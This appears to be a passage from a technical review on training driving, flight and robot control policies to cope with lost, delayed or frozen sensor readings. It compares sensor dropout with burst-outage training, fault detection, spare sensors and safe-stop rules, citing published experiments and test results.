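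The effect of an image disturbance on recordings could differ greatly from its effect on the street. Simulated raindrops changed the steering commands considerably in the recordings, yet the car completed the route with the heaviest version. Reducing the image to coarse blocks changed the commands about an eighth as much on average, but at the highest setting the car oversteered and failed after 72% of the route. On the street, unlike in a recording, a steering error changes the car's position and therefore the next image.

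The disturbance most like sensor loss cut pieces out of the camera image. At the two highest settings, the car steered so erratically that the test could not begin. At the middle setting, it did not turn sharply enough in a bend, and at the next lower setting it completed the route.

The lidar system was sensitive to different problems. It completed the route at every setting when whole regions of the scan were missing, but failed at every setting when random false points appeared. In tests on recorded data with false points, it still found 96% of the objects it had found in clean scans. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the scans during the drives. They think this prevented the planning software from settling on a stable path, which would explain how a system can hit an object that it detects in nearly every scan.

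The researchers then trained the camera network further, using the original images together with one disturbed copy of each. They compared it with the original network in real bad conditions, with three drives in each. These are the numbers of completed drives:

| Condition | Original network | Network trained with disturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
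| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network completed only one of the 12 drives in bad conditions, and the retrained one completed all 12. The retrained network also followed the normal path slightly more closely in good conditions. The artificial disturbances used in retraining were often crude, but they prepared the network for real mud and glare. This is the best evidence so far that training with damaged inputs can help a real car.

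However, the result has a narrow scope. Both networks were trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons and with different parked cars. Twelve successful drives are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. At 20 km/h, the car covers less than three metres in half a second, compared with 15 metres in the motorway example. In every test, the camera still showed part of the street.

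When an obstruction hides something completely, the information has to come from another source. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives driving networks stored street-level photographs of the next 100 metres of the route. If snow covers the camera, a photograph can still show a stop sign ahead. The networks learn how much weight to give the photographs, which may be out of date or from slightly the wrong place.

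Adding the photographs raised the scores of four driving networks by between 1% and 31% on a difficult benchmark that evaluates planned paths without letting the network drive continuously. Yeon and colleagues also report that the photographs make driving more robust when the sensor data are corrupted. A stored photograph can replace a missing view of a sign or a junction, but it cannot show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

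### Depending on the car's own past

A policy can also depend too heavily on an input that never fails. *AutoE2E* (Khawaja, El Mawas and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving network from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source software for self-driving cars. The network learned by imitating recorded human drivers. Besides six camera feeds, a map and a route, it receives the car's speed, acceleration, yaw rate (how fast it is turning) and path curvature over the past 6.4 seconds.

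The network performed well on recordings. Over the first second, its planned path was on average about 18 centimetres from the driver's. The same version then drove in a simulator built from real scenes. It hit nothing, but in four of five scenes it left the road between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after taking control.

They traced the failure to the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning. Human drivers turn smoothly, so in recordings the current yaw rate is an excellent predictor of the yaw rate a moment later. A network can reduce its training error by copying that value instead of working out from the cameras where the road goes. The copied value is nearly always right while a human is driving, but once the network is driving, it copies the results of its own mistakes. For example, if a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to turn by one degree per second for no reason and keeps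 doing so, it will be 1.4 metres off course after four seconds.

To check this explanation, the researchers replayed the scenes with the history of yaw rates set to zero, so the network received no record of its past turns. The planned path was then much straighter, staying within about two degrees of straight ahead even where the car had drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane in the earlier drive. This was only a replay, so it does not show that the car would have stayed on the road.

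Khawaja and colleagues propose randomly hiding the history during training, adding noise to it or shortening it, but they have not yet reported testing any of these. Hiding the history would apply sensor dropout to make the network use its cameras, even though no sensor has failed. The need for this would be easy to miss because the network's reliance on the yaw rate kept its error on recordings low. Hiding the yaw rate might increase that error while improving the driving.

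### Aircraft and drones

Policies trained by reinforcement learning have flown real aircraft, mostly small ones. In 2022, an autonomous racing drone called Swift, using a policy trained in simulation, won races against human champions. That year, the US defence research agency DARPA also tested agents developed with machine learning on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with safety pilots on board. No airliner in passenger service is known to use such a policy.

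The term "fault-tolerant", common in research on learned flight control, can refer to two quite different problems. An actuator fault affects the parts that carry out commands, such as a motor or a control surface on the wing or tail. The aircraft no longer responds to commands as it should, but the sensors still measure how it is moving. If the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, lose 70% of their effect, the controller can detect that the roll is too slow and move them further. They need to move about 3.3 times as far as usual, which is possible only if that is within their limit.

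With a sensor fault, the aircraft still responds to commands, but the controller no longer receives accurate measurements of that response. If the roll reading freezes at zero during a turn, moving the ailerons further would make the problem worse. Success with faults that change how the aircraft responds is therefore weak evidence of success with sensor faults, and vice versa.

Dally and van Kampen worked mainly on faults in the aircraft itself. In 2022 they used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a simulated jet. It completed a climbing turn with the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, and also with ailerons that had lost 70% of their effect. It also coped with icing, structural damage and a shifted centre of gravity. They also tested it on sensor readings with random noise and a constant error, which is a mild silent fault. A Pitot probe that reads 60 knots instead of 275 is a much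 more severe fault, and a controller that copes with a jammed rudder could still respond badly to it.

In 2024, Aikins and colleagues studied a problem closer to sensor loss. They trained a simulated drone to land on a moving platform while its observations disappeared at random moments ("flicker"). Their policy used an LSTM as memory and achieved up to 50% more successful landings than PPO without an LSTM. They also changed the training algorithm, so the memory may not account for the whole difference. Flicker mostly produces short gaps, so the result is weak evidence about a sensor that stays blocked for the rest of a flight.

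No published flight test appears to have compared how policies trained with and without sensor dropout or observational dropout perform after a sensor fails. The closest evidence comes from two demonstration flights in which Rehberg and Alexis's small quadrotor lost a camera.

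## Does random dropout prepare a controller for the failures that occur?

Most of the experiments described so far hid readings at random. Real faults have causes such as ice, which can block a speed probe for half a minute, or low sun, which can dazzle a camera just as a car reaches a crossing. Compared with random losses, these may last longer, affect a more important sensor, coincide with danger or give the controller no sign that anything is wrong.

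### Long gaps

Freeman and colleagues' simulated car could still get round its track with 70% of the frames hidden. But they hid each frame independently, which produces mostly short gaps. At any given moment, the chance that the next 30 frames are all hidden is 0.7³⁰, or about 2 in 100,000. At ten frames per second, that is a three-second outage, during which a car on a motorway travels 90 metres.

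A million frames of such training, or about 28 hours of driving, would contain roughly 210,000 gaps averaging 3.3 frames. Only about seven would last three seconds or more. That is probably too few to learn from, and gaps this rare hardly affect the average return that training maximises.

An engineer can fix this by hiding frames in bursts. In a two-state process, a working sensor fails at each step with probability f and a failed one recovers with probability r, so the average outage lasts 1/r steps and the share of readings lost is f/(f + r). With r = 1/30 and f = 0.078, training still hides 70% of frames, but a million frames contain about 8,700 outages of three seconds or more instead of seven.

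Control engineers recognised the problem before it came up in reinforcement learning. *The Burst Failure Influence on the H∞ Norm* (2018) points out that designing a controller from the average loss rate alone means assuming that losses are independent. In reinforcement learning, *MEMBOT* criticises earlier work for leaving out outages that are correlated in time, but its own training formula hides data independently at each step.

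Training can also keep the same sensors off for a whole episode. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) does this for a controller that shapes the hot plasma in a fusion device. At the start of each episode, each of 114 sensors has a 30% chance of being off until the end. The controller isn't told which readings are missing and has to infer it. It performed almost as well as a controller trained for one fixed set of missing sensors.

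### Burst training at a road junction

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* trained controllers on burst failures at a simulated four-way junction. The controller chooses which group of lanes gets a green light, based on each group's longest queue and the time since its last green light. A failed sensor reports an empty queue, with no indication that it has failed.

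Some controllers also trained with ordinary dropout, not sensor dropout. These are the average travel times in seconds, after training on the same kind of failure:

| Failures | Single lanes, no dropout | Single lanes, ordinary dropout | Whole lane groups, no dropout | Whole lane groups, ordinary dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of readings lost, 20 steps on average | 315 | 222 | 355 | 286 |
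| 16% of readings lost, 200 steps on average | 259 | 233 | 437 | 281 |
| One failure lasting two hours | 223 | 215 | 241 | 234 |

With every sensor working, the average was 202 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for conventional signals that respond to traffic. Training with burst failures alone therefore left the learned controller worse than conventional signals in three of the six cases, but adding ordinary dropout made it better in all six. According to the study, this is because ordinary dropout makes the network learn several ways of reaching a decision from different combinations of inputs.

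This is good evidence that practising the right kind of failure may not be enough. It is weaker evidence about the effect of bursts themselves, because the study did not compare them with independent losses at the same rate. The controller also had no memory, and during a failure it relied on the other lanes and its timers. These were as useful at step 200 as at step 1, so it makes sense that failures ten times longer hardly changed the results with dropout. By contrast, a car that has to predict its position from an old reading does so less accurately as the failure continues.

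### Do longer outages in training help?

In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) tested burst training on a system that does have to predict. A simulated wheeled robot followed a figure-of-eight path. It estimated its position from its wheel movements and corrected the estimate's slow drift whenever it could detect known landmarks. Recurrent networks refined the estimate and a fixed rule steered the robot, so the experiment tested learned estimation rather than a learned policy.

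The standard networks trained on landmark outages of 0.6 to 2.7 seconds. Others trained on a larger set of recordings, half of which contained an extra outage of 3.2 to 5.8 seconds. In the hardest test, which combined a long outage with wheel slip, noise and few landmarks, the longer outages in training reduced the typical distance from the path from 1.72 to 1.06 metres for a GRU that corrected a Kalman filter. The distance fell from 1.94 to 1.42 metres for another type of recurrent network correcting the same filter.

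When an outage was the only problem, the second network got worse at every outage length tested. Its error for a 3.4-second outage rose from 0.34 to 0.82 metres. The GRU improved clearly only for the two longest outages. Networks that corrected wheel measurements alone, without a Kalman filter, did not benefit even in the combined test. Raghavan and Singh also matched the outage lengths in training to those in the test while keeping the amount of training data fixed, but this gave no consistent advantage.

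Bursts are not always harder to cope with than independent losses. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) compared the two for robots that exchange messages while navigating. With 40% of messages lost, the robots completed 55.0% of their waypoints under independent losses and 58.3% under bursts. With 80% lost, they completed 10.0% under independent losses and 8.3% under bursts. Each figure is based on only 30 episodes, so the differences could be chance. An engineer should include long outages in training, but has to test whether they helped the particular controller.

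### The most damaging loss

Hiding every input equally often can also leave a policy unable to work without an important one, as happened with the simulated robot Ant. The average return with one input missing can conceal this weakness. Suppose a policy with 105 inputs earns a return of 3,000 when any one of 104 of them is missing, but only 100 when the last is missing. Its average is 2,972, yet the policy is useless if the sensor that supplies the last input fails.

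Stahlhofen and colleagues therefore train for the worst case. If V(π, u) is the expected return of policy π when input u is missing, their objective is

max over π of [min over u of V(π, u)].

The aim of training is to find the policy that performs best when an imaginary opponent removes the input whose loss does the most damage. Training with uniform hiding instead maximises the average of V over all the inputs.

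In practice, the opponent follows the sampling rule described earlier, which favours harmful losses. Its full form is

probability of hiding u ∝ 1 / (V(π, u) − l + ε).

Here l is a lower limit on the return, set to 0 in the experiments, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Stahlhofen and colleagues did not always hide the worst input, because that could make training unstable and cause the policy to lose its ability to work without the others.

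They tested the method in the physics simulator MuJoCo on three robots that had to move forward as far as possible without falling. Hopper has one leg and 11 inputs, Walker has two legs and 17 inputs, and Ant has four legs and 105 inputs. The method's advantage over uniform hiding, averaged over five training runs, grew with the number of inputs.

The experiments ran only in simulation, and each removed just one input for the whole episode. Extending the method to several missing inputs would take a lot of computation, because it has to run test episodes with each possible combination removed. Ant has 105 inputs, which form 5,460 pairs. Stahlhofen and colleagues plan to look for ways to estimate the damage with less computation.

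The sampling rule also does not distinguish between missing inputs that the policy has not yet learned to handle and those that no policy could handle, which is a problem for vehicles. If three inputs give returns of 100, 3,000 and 3,000 when missing, training hides the first 94% of the time. This is sensible if the policy can learn to do without that input, but if it is the car's only forward view, most of the training is wasted.

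Random hiding can also fail to break a policy's dependence on its main sensor. Shikada and colleagues measured how much their two-armed robot relied on each type of input, as shares adding up to 1. After training that hid types of input at random, vision still had a share of 0.95. After training that mainly hid the dominant input, the shares were 0.37 for vision, 0.34 for the robot's own state and 0.29 for the written instruction.

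### Losses with a common cause

Two sensors that each fail 1% of the time fail together 0.01% of the time if their faults are independent. If they also share a power supply that fails 0.1% of the time, they fail together about eleven times as often. Fog can affect a camera and a lidar at once, and if the computer that processes all the sensor data crashes, the controller receives none of it.

Liu and colleagues' version of sensor dropout covers some of this, because it draws every combination of three sensors equally often. Hiding many inputs independently does not, because a large group of them will almost never be hidden together. The fusion controller has 71 probes and 43 loops. The chance that all 43 loops are off together in training is 0.3⁴³, or about 3 in 10²³, so training never includes losing them all at once. If the loops shared a power supply or a data connection, one fault could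 disable them all.

The remedy is to hide inputs together when a single fault could affect them all. An engineer could list which sensors depend on the same cable, power supply, lens cover or computer, and simulate the failure of each shared part. For an airliner, a blocked Pitot probe would have to corrupt the altitude and vertical speed readings as well as airspeed.

Sensor failures can also be more common in difficult conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rains heavily for 5% of a car's driving time, but 80% of its camera failures happen in heavy rain. If training hides the camera at random, 95% of the simulated failures happen in better weather. From a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car needs 75 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and 150 metres on a wet road, where it can brake at only 3. A policy trained mostly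 on dry-road failures may therefore wait too long to brake when the camera fails in the rain.

A simulator can reproduce this connection by making the camera more likely to fail when the sun is low, the rain is heavy or a lorry is throwing up spray. The engineer has to estimate how strongly each condition affects each sensor. Accident investigations, such as the one into Tesla's low-visibility crashes, can help identify which conditions to include, but they don't show how often cameras fail without a crash.

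Random dropout also teaches a policy that readings will return regardless of its actions. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) shows why this can be wrong for a quadrotor drone that navigates by camera. In one kind of outage, the camera frames return after eight seconds. In another, they are missing only in certain places. The two look identical to the drone when they begin but require opposite responses.

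If the outage is timed, the drone should stop and wait. Doing so completed 93 of 96 flights, while flying on blindly led to 7 to 12 serious failures, depending on the tracking system. If the outage depends on position, waiting leaves the drone where the camera does not work, so it has to move on. The researchers score a controller by its completion rate in whichever kind of outage it handles worse, so it cannot do well by always waiting or always moving. Training only on randomly timed gaps gives a policy no incentive to learn to move.

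### Frozen cameras

When training hides sensor readings, it usually makes the loss obvious with a mask indicator or a row of zeros. A frozen camera gives no such sign, because it repeats an image that was correct when the fault began. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and black camera images on robot arms that follow written instructions. The two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, had learned from demonstrations, and each used a camera viewing the whole scene and another on the robot's wrist.

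In simulation, a frozen camera image impaired both policies more than a black one. π0.5 completed 28.9% of its tasks and GR00T 51.6% when the scene camera went black, but each completed less than 10% when it froze. With a frozen wrist camera, the movement commands were almost identical to normal ones for the first second, but within a few seconds their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. A monitor that checked only for unusual commands would therefore detect little at first.

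A frozen camera also made failures more dangerous. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 21.3% of the time with a black wrist-camera image and never with a frozen one. It knocked other objects out of place in 5.3% of attempts with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. It pressed hard against something for a sustained period in 36% of attempts with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

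Suh and colleagues then trained π0.5 with black images in 20% of the training examples, a form of sensor dropout. Training with a black scene camera raised success from about 22% to 94.7% when that camera went black, close to the rate with a working camera. When the camera froze, success rose from 2.7% to 53.0%. The same training for the wrist camera raised success with frozen images from zero to 30.0%. Training on an obvious fault (black images) thus gave partial protection against a silent one (frozen images), presumably because the policy relied less on the affected camera.

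In a version of π0.5 that received no joint readings, training with the wrist camera's image blacked out greatly reduced excessive joint speeds when that camera froze. But the share of time the robot spent touching things it should not have rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Rejecting surprising inputs

Conventional fault detection compares a sensor with other sensors or with a model of the vehicle. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses a learned world model to detect faults. The world model predicts a probability distribution over the current state before each observation arrives, then computes a second distribution that takes the observation into account. Surprise is the difference between the two distributions, and a faulty sensor tends to increase it.

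Suppose both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The surprise is then the squared distance between their means, divided by 2 × 5². If the car's predicted position is 20 cm left of centre and a reading moves the estimate to 22 cm, the surprise is 0.08. If a faulty reading moves the estimate to 60 cm, the surprise is 32.

The controller first measures each sensor's surprise separately. It then switches sensors off one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination that gives the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes at most 14 calculations instead of one for each of the 127 possible combinations.

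The method depends on sensor dropout. If a world model had never trained without a particular sensor, losing that input would itself cause surprise, so switching off the sensor when it was faulty could make matters worse. The researchers therefore hide a random number of sensors at each training step, always leaving at least one.

They tested the method in CARLA on three tasks: stopping at a sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Up to five sensors were subject to random noise, glare, unstable brightness or lag, in which old frames repeat for several steps. The controller received no fault signal. With ordinary training, a controller's score often fell to around zero or below as more sensors failed. Another controller had the masked training that Peri and colleagues used on Cassie but no way to detect faults. It did better but remained sensitive to glare and lag. The controller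 that rejected sensors with surprising readings scored highest overall and lost relatively little, although lag reduced every controller's score. The method also did well on three simpler navigation tasks with three overlapping cameras.

These results suggest that sensor dropout needs a fault detector to be useful against silent faults. But the tests were favourable in that at least one sensor always worked. Several of the "sensors" in CARLA were also overhead maps that the simulator drew from perfect information. A single intact map could show where the road and the other vehicles were, which no single sensor on a real car can do.

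The researchers also compared training with and without sensor dropout on six driving and navigation tasks. Sensor dropout slowed early learning, but the final scores were similar or slightly higher and varied less. They report only training curves for this comparison, apparently from runs without sensor faults. The results therefore suggest that sensor dropout does little harm to performance, but they do not show how much of the protection came from dropout rather than from rejecting sensors.

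A version for a single camera rejects suspicious frames and continues on the world model's predictions until an acceptable frame arrives. This is close to observational dropout, with a detector instead of a random schedule. On the four-lane road, the researchers compared two detectors while corrupting 75% of the frames. One was a classifier that had trained on 200,000 images, with and without random noise. The other used surprise. These are the average driving scores:

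| Fault | Classifier trained on random noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did better on the fault it was trained on and on one other, but failed badly on the remaining three. Surprise scored lower on the familiar faults, but its average was never negative. The scores varied widely, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern shows that a detector can handle new faults as poorly as a policy can.

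Rejecting inputs may also help a car carry out a cautious manoeuvre. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tested a simulated car on an unfamiliar event of the kind an accident or a blocked road might cause. The car failed every time without a special response. When instructed to respond cautiously, it still failed 63.3% of the time because the strange observations disturbed its estimate of the state. The failure rate fell to 7.7% when it also rejected those observations.

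The method's main danger is that it may discard a correct reading because the reading is surprising. A child running into the road is hard to predict, so if the camera detects the child and another sensor does not, the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise may be the one without the camera. A car that used this method would need a way to distinguish an unexpected event from a broken sensor, for example by checking whether a second sensor of a different type reports the same thing.

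### What a test set of failures should contain

A useful test set would include conditions that the random schedule in training rarely or never produces:

- Every sensor fails alone, for half a second, for several seconds and for the rest of the journey. Some failures begin before the vehicle sets off, others in the middle of a bend or a manoeuvre.
- Sensors that share a power supply, a cable, a computer or an exposure to weather fail together, and in some tests everything fails.
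- Losses depend on the situation, such as glare at low sun or a camera that works again only after the vehicle has moved.
- Sensors freeze, lag, drift or report a constant error without any flag. Mittag and colleagues add a subtler fault by shuffling some readings in time, so that each value is plausible but no longer fits the others.
- An actuator sticks while every sensor works. Mittag and colleagues include this fault as well, and it would show whether a detector wrongly blames a sensor when the vehicle does not respond as expected.
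- A failed sensor starts working again, since the controller then has to correct whatever errors it made during the gap.
- No sensor fails, but something unexpected happens on the road. This tests whether the detector rejects correct readings.

The test should include some types of fault that were absent from training, because a controller may do well on the faults it practised and badly on others. The tests also have to be closed-loop. Raghavan and Singh tried to pick the best of six position estimators for each of 24 sensing conditions without letting the estimators affect the robot's path. They chose wrongly in 5 conditions when they replayed recordings with the landmark readings included, and in 18 when they tested how well each estimator predicted two seconds without landmarks.

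Results should include the worst condition as well as the average, and count collisions and near misses separately from completed journeys. On a real robot arm whose scene camera showed only black, π0.5 completed nine of ten attempts, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have.

Ruling out a rare failure also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a controller crashes in less than 1% of runs under one condition, an engineer needs about 300 runs without a crash. Twenty conditions would take 6,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible with a real car.

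## How does it compare with spare sensors, fault detection and a safe stop?

Engineers were designing vehicles to cope with failed sensors long before reinforcement learning. They fit more sensors than the vehicle needs, compare the readings to find a faulty one, estimate the missing quantity from the rest, and bring the vehicle to a safe state if that is not enough. Training a policy with some readings hidden can improve how the vehicle moves after a fault, but it relies on these other measures to find the fault and to provide the policy with usable readings.

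### Voting with one wrong reading

Suppose a car rounds a gentle bend at 20 metres per second. A gyroscope measures its yaw rate, but the car can also calculate this in two other ways. The outer wheels travel faster than the inner ones, so the difference in their speeds, divided by the distance between them, gives one estimate. The steering angle and the car's speed give another. The three values, in radians per second, are:

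gyroscope 0.00, wheel speeds 0.10, steering 0.11.

The average is 0.07, about a third too low. The median is 0.10, so the gyroscope's error hardly affects it. If the program allows any two values to differ by up to 0.03, it also finds that the gyroscope disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. It can therefore reject the gyroscope and keep using the wheel speeds.

Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, and isolation means working out which sensor is responsible. Comparing two values is enough to detect a fault, but isolating it by comparison takes three. After rejecting the gyroscope, the car has only two estimates left, so it could detect a second fault but not isolate it.

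If the allowed difference is too small, ordinary noise makes the program reject good sensors, but if it is too large, the program misses a slow drift. At 20 metres per second, a constant error of 0.03 radians per second puts the car 1.2 metres off course after two seconds if nothing else corrects it.

Voting also fails when most of the values are wrong for the same reason. On ice, a car may slide straight on while its front wheels point into the bend. The gyroscope is then correct, but the slipping wheels can make both of the other estimates wrong, so that they outvote it. Three identical sensors share even more weaknesses, such as the icing that affected the probes on Air France 447. Engineers therefore use sensors that work on different physical principles where they can.

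A program like this could supply the mask indicator that the experimenters gave to Cassie's policy. It works best for simple quantities such as speed or yaw rate. A camera image and a lidar scan must first be converted into a comparable quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

### Choosing which sensors to duplicate

Spare sensors cost money, weight and power, so an engineer has to decide which ones are worth having. Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, treat this as a budget problem for a policy that has already finished training. At the start of an episode, sensor i fails with probability dᵢ and delivers zeros until the end. A backup costs cᵢ and lowers the probability of losing the reading to dᵢ², because both sensors then have to fail. The task is to choose backups that

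maximise the expected return, subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ C,

where xᵢ is 1 if sensor i gets a backup and 0 if not, and C is the budget.

Eleven sensors can fail in 2,048 combinations, too many to test thoroughly, so the method considers only the 67 cases in which at most two sensors fail. If each sensor fails 10% of the time, these cases cover 91% of episodes. The method runs the policy with each sensor and each pair removed, spending more test episodes on pairs whose average return is still changing. It then estimates the value of each backup alone and how much that value changes when another sensor also has a backup. Tabu search, a standard search procedure, looks for the best combination of backups within the budget.

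Nüßlein and colleagues tested the method on eight standard simulated tasks and a simulated robot arm that lifts a cube, with ten randomly generated sets of costs and failure probabilities for each. The last column below gives the chosen backups' gain as a share of the gain from backing up every sensor, which would have exceeded the budget:

| Task | Return without backups | Return with chosen backups | Return with every sensor backed up | Share of possible gain |
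|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 424.0 | 493.3 | 498.7 | 93% |
| Acrobot | −91.38 | −86.73 | −83.01 | 56% |
| LunarLander | 200.1 | 241.5 | 249.5 | 84% |
| Hopper | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 | 56% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,119 | 9,643 | 10,711 | 59% |
| Walker2D | 2,402 | 3,388 | 4,097 | 58% |
| BipedalWalker | 160.2 | 215.5 | 273.0 | 49% |
| Swimmer | 272.6 | 329.6 | 341.7 | 82% |
| Robot arm | 22.27 | 29.41 | 30.41 | 88% |

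On the first four tasks, the researchers could also check every possible choice, and the method had found the best one. They did not compare the method with a simple rule, such as backing up the most important sensors first, so it is unclear how much better the more elaborate calculation is.

The formula dᵢ² assumes that a sensor and its backup fail independently, so it overstates the value of the backup when mud or a power failure would disable both.

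The policies in this study were trained without sensor dropout, which probably makes some backups look more valuable than they would be with it. Suppose a policy's average return is 3,000 with every sensor working and 1,000 without one that fails 10% of the time. An independent backup with the same failure rate cuts the chance of losing that reading from 10% to 1%, so it raises the expected return by 0.09 × 2,000 = 180 points. If training with sensor dropout raised the return without that sensor to 2,800, the same backup would add only 18 points. An engineer should therefore train the policy with dropout first, then buy backups for the sensors it still cannot do without.

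### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers agreed for nearly two decades that an automated vehicle needs several kinds of sensor to make up for each other's weaknesses. Tesla broke with this view in 2016, and its cars now drive using cameras.

In August 2026, Waymo argued that its first 200 million driverless miles had settled the debate over whether to combine different types of sensor, in favour of combining them. Its cars use lidar for precise three-dimensional shape, cameras for signs and traffic-light colours, and radar for speed and for seeing through heavy rain, fog or dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three than with one or more removed (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has not published figures for that comparison.

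Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made a more detailed case in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), an article openly critical of Tesla. Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes and that cameras are a reasonable choice for a system that assists a driver. But he argues that weak sensing makes progress level off too early for a car that has to be much safer than a human. In one of his examples, a camera showed almost nothing during a dust storm in Phoenix, while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In another, a tree branch caught on a Waymo car and blocked a camera. The wipers could not remove the branch, but the car drove itself back to its depot using its other sensors.

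Tesla gives three reasons for using cameras alone. Elon Musk called lidar sensors expensive and unnecessary in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in January 2026 that cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it (New India Abroad). Musk has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Electrek (2025).

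The cost argument is weakening as lidar gets cheaper. Musk's question about disagreement is a serious one, but it has an answer. Take 10,000 moments, with invented numbers, of which 100 have an obstacle ahead. The radar reports 90 of the 100 obstacles and also gives a false alarm in 2% of the other moments, which makes 198. The camera never gives a false alarm, but it misses 1% of obstacles in clear weather and 70% in fog. When the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, the chance that it is real is

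clear weather: 0.9 / (0.9 + 198) = 0.5%
fog: 63 / (63 + 198) = 24%.

The car should rely on its camera in clear weather and brake in fog. To do this, it has to determine how well each sensor is working, and a network can get this wrong. The one in CARLA shifted its reliance to a camera that was also deteriorating. Removing the radar ends the disagreement between the sensors, but in fog the radar is the only sensor that detects 63 of the 100 obstacles.

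Elluswamy's argument is strongest when the cameras have a clear view. In Mohta and colleagues' recordings of city traffic, a network that had never had radar detected vehicles as well as one that had it. But better software cannot recover what a covered lens blocks. A camera-only car can still be safe if it detects that it can't see and stops in time, and NHTSA is now investigating whether Tesla's cars can do this. A camera-only car would have to stop more often than one with other sensors to fall back on.

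The companies' driving records do not settle the dispute. Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, while Tesla's had driven 380,000 miles without supervision. Tesla's mileage is far too low to measure the rate of serious injuries. Waymo's record also reflects the whole design of its cars, not just their sensors. Waymo has a commercial interest in the outcome too, because the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start, as Axios points out.

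The choice of sensors also limits what sensor dropout can achieve. In a camera-only car, it can train a policy to cope with a leaf on one lens, but not with fog that blocks every camera's view.

### The seconds before a safe stop

Stopping takes time, and the car has to steer throughout. European rules for driverless vehicles set a target of braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared during a safe stop, except after a severe failure. Stopping at that rate from 30 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds and 112 metres. If the forward camera fails at the start and the car holds its course with a heading error of half a degree, it ends up a metre to one side. That is enough to cross the lane line, because a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 80 centimetres to spare on each side.

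Training on hidden readings can help most in these seconds. A policy trained with its camera readings hidden may keep its lane using lidar, wheel speeds and its memory of the road ahead. An engineer could also write a separate fallback controller for each set of remaining sensors, but eight sensors would require up to 255 controllers, including one for the complete set. Sensor dropout trains one policy for all of these sets. If the remaining sensors are good enough, the car might be able to drive slowly to a safer place instead of stopping in the road, as the Waymo car with the branch did.

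The policy still needs at least one working sensor that measures what matters, and a separate signal that marks which readings to ignore. It also should not have sole control over when to stop. A policy trained to keep earning reward with sensors missing may keep driving when it should stop, especially if the reward for progress is large and crashes were rare in training. A separate program can enforce limits, for example by slowing the car when only one forward sensor remains and stopping it when none remain.

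If a policy copes so well that the car drives normally with one sensor broken, nobody may notice until a second one fails. The fault detector therefore has to report the first failure so that it can be repaired, even when the driving is unaffected.

### When switching off is dangerous

Many industrial machines have an emergency stop that cuts the power, because a machine that isn't moving can do little harm. But cutting the power isn't safe for a machine that needs it to stay upright or in the air. A quadrotor that cuts its motors at 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. If a walking robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the ground is leaning by 2 degrees when its motors stop, it will be leaning by 20 degrees less than a second later, even if its legs stay rigid.

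Engineers call a system that has to keep working after a fault "fail-operational". A drone's safe state is on the ground, and it has to control its descent to get there. A walking robot may have to stand still or sit down. An airliner over an ocean may need to keep flying for hours. No controller can rely on old readings for nearly that long, so the airliner needs spare sensors and a controller that can use them.

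Handing control to a pilot works as a fallback only if the pilot can understand the situation in time, and the crew of Air France 447 did not. In an aircraft, training a controller with some sensor readings hidden may be most useful for giving the crew that time, but no flight test has shown that this works.

### What the rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires driverless vehicles to diagnose their own faults and assess whether they can still drive. A vehicle may continue after a fault that does not significantly affect its performance. Otherwise, it must make a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. These rules are from the original text, which the European Commission has since amended. The current version dates from March 2026, but the original gives a good idea of the approach.

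The regulation does not prescribe a set of sensors. The manufacturer has to explain how the design deals with faults, for example by continuing with part of the system, switching to a backup, using different systems for the same function or removing the automated function. The manufacturer also has to describe how each input affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is difficult for a large neural network, but tests with each sensor removed in turn could show part of that effect.

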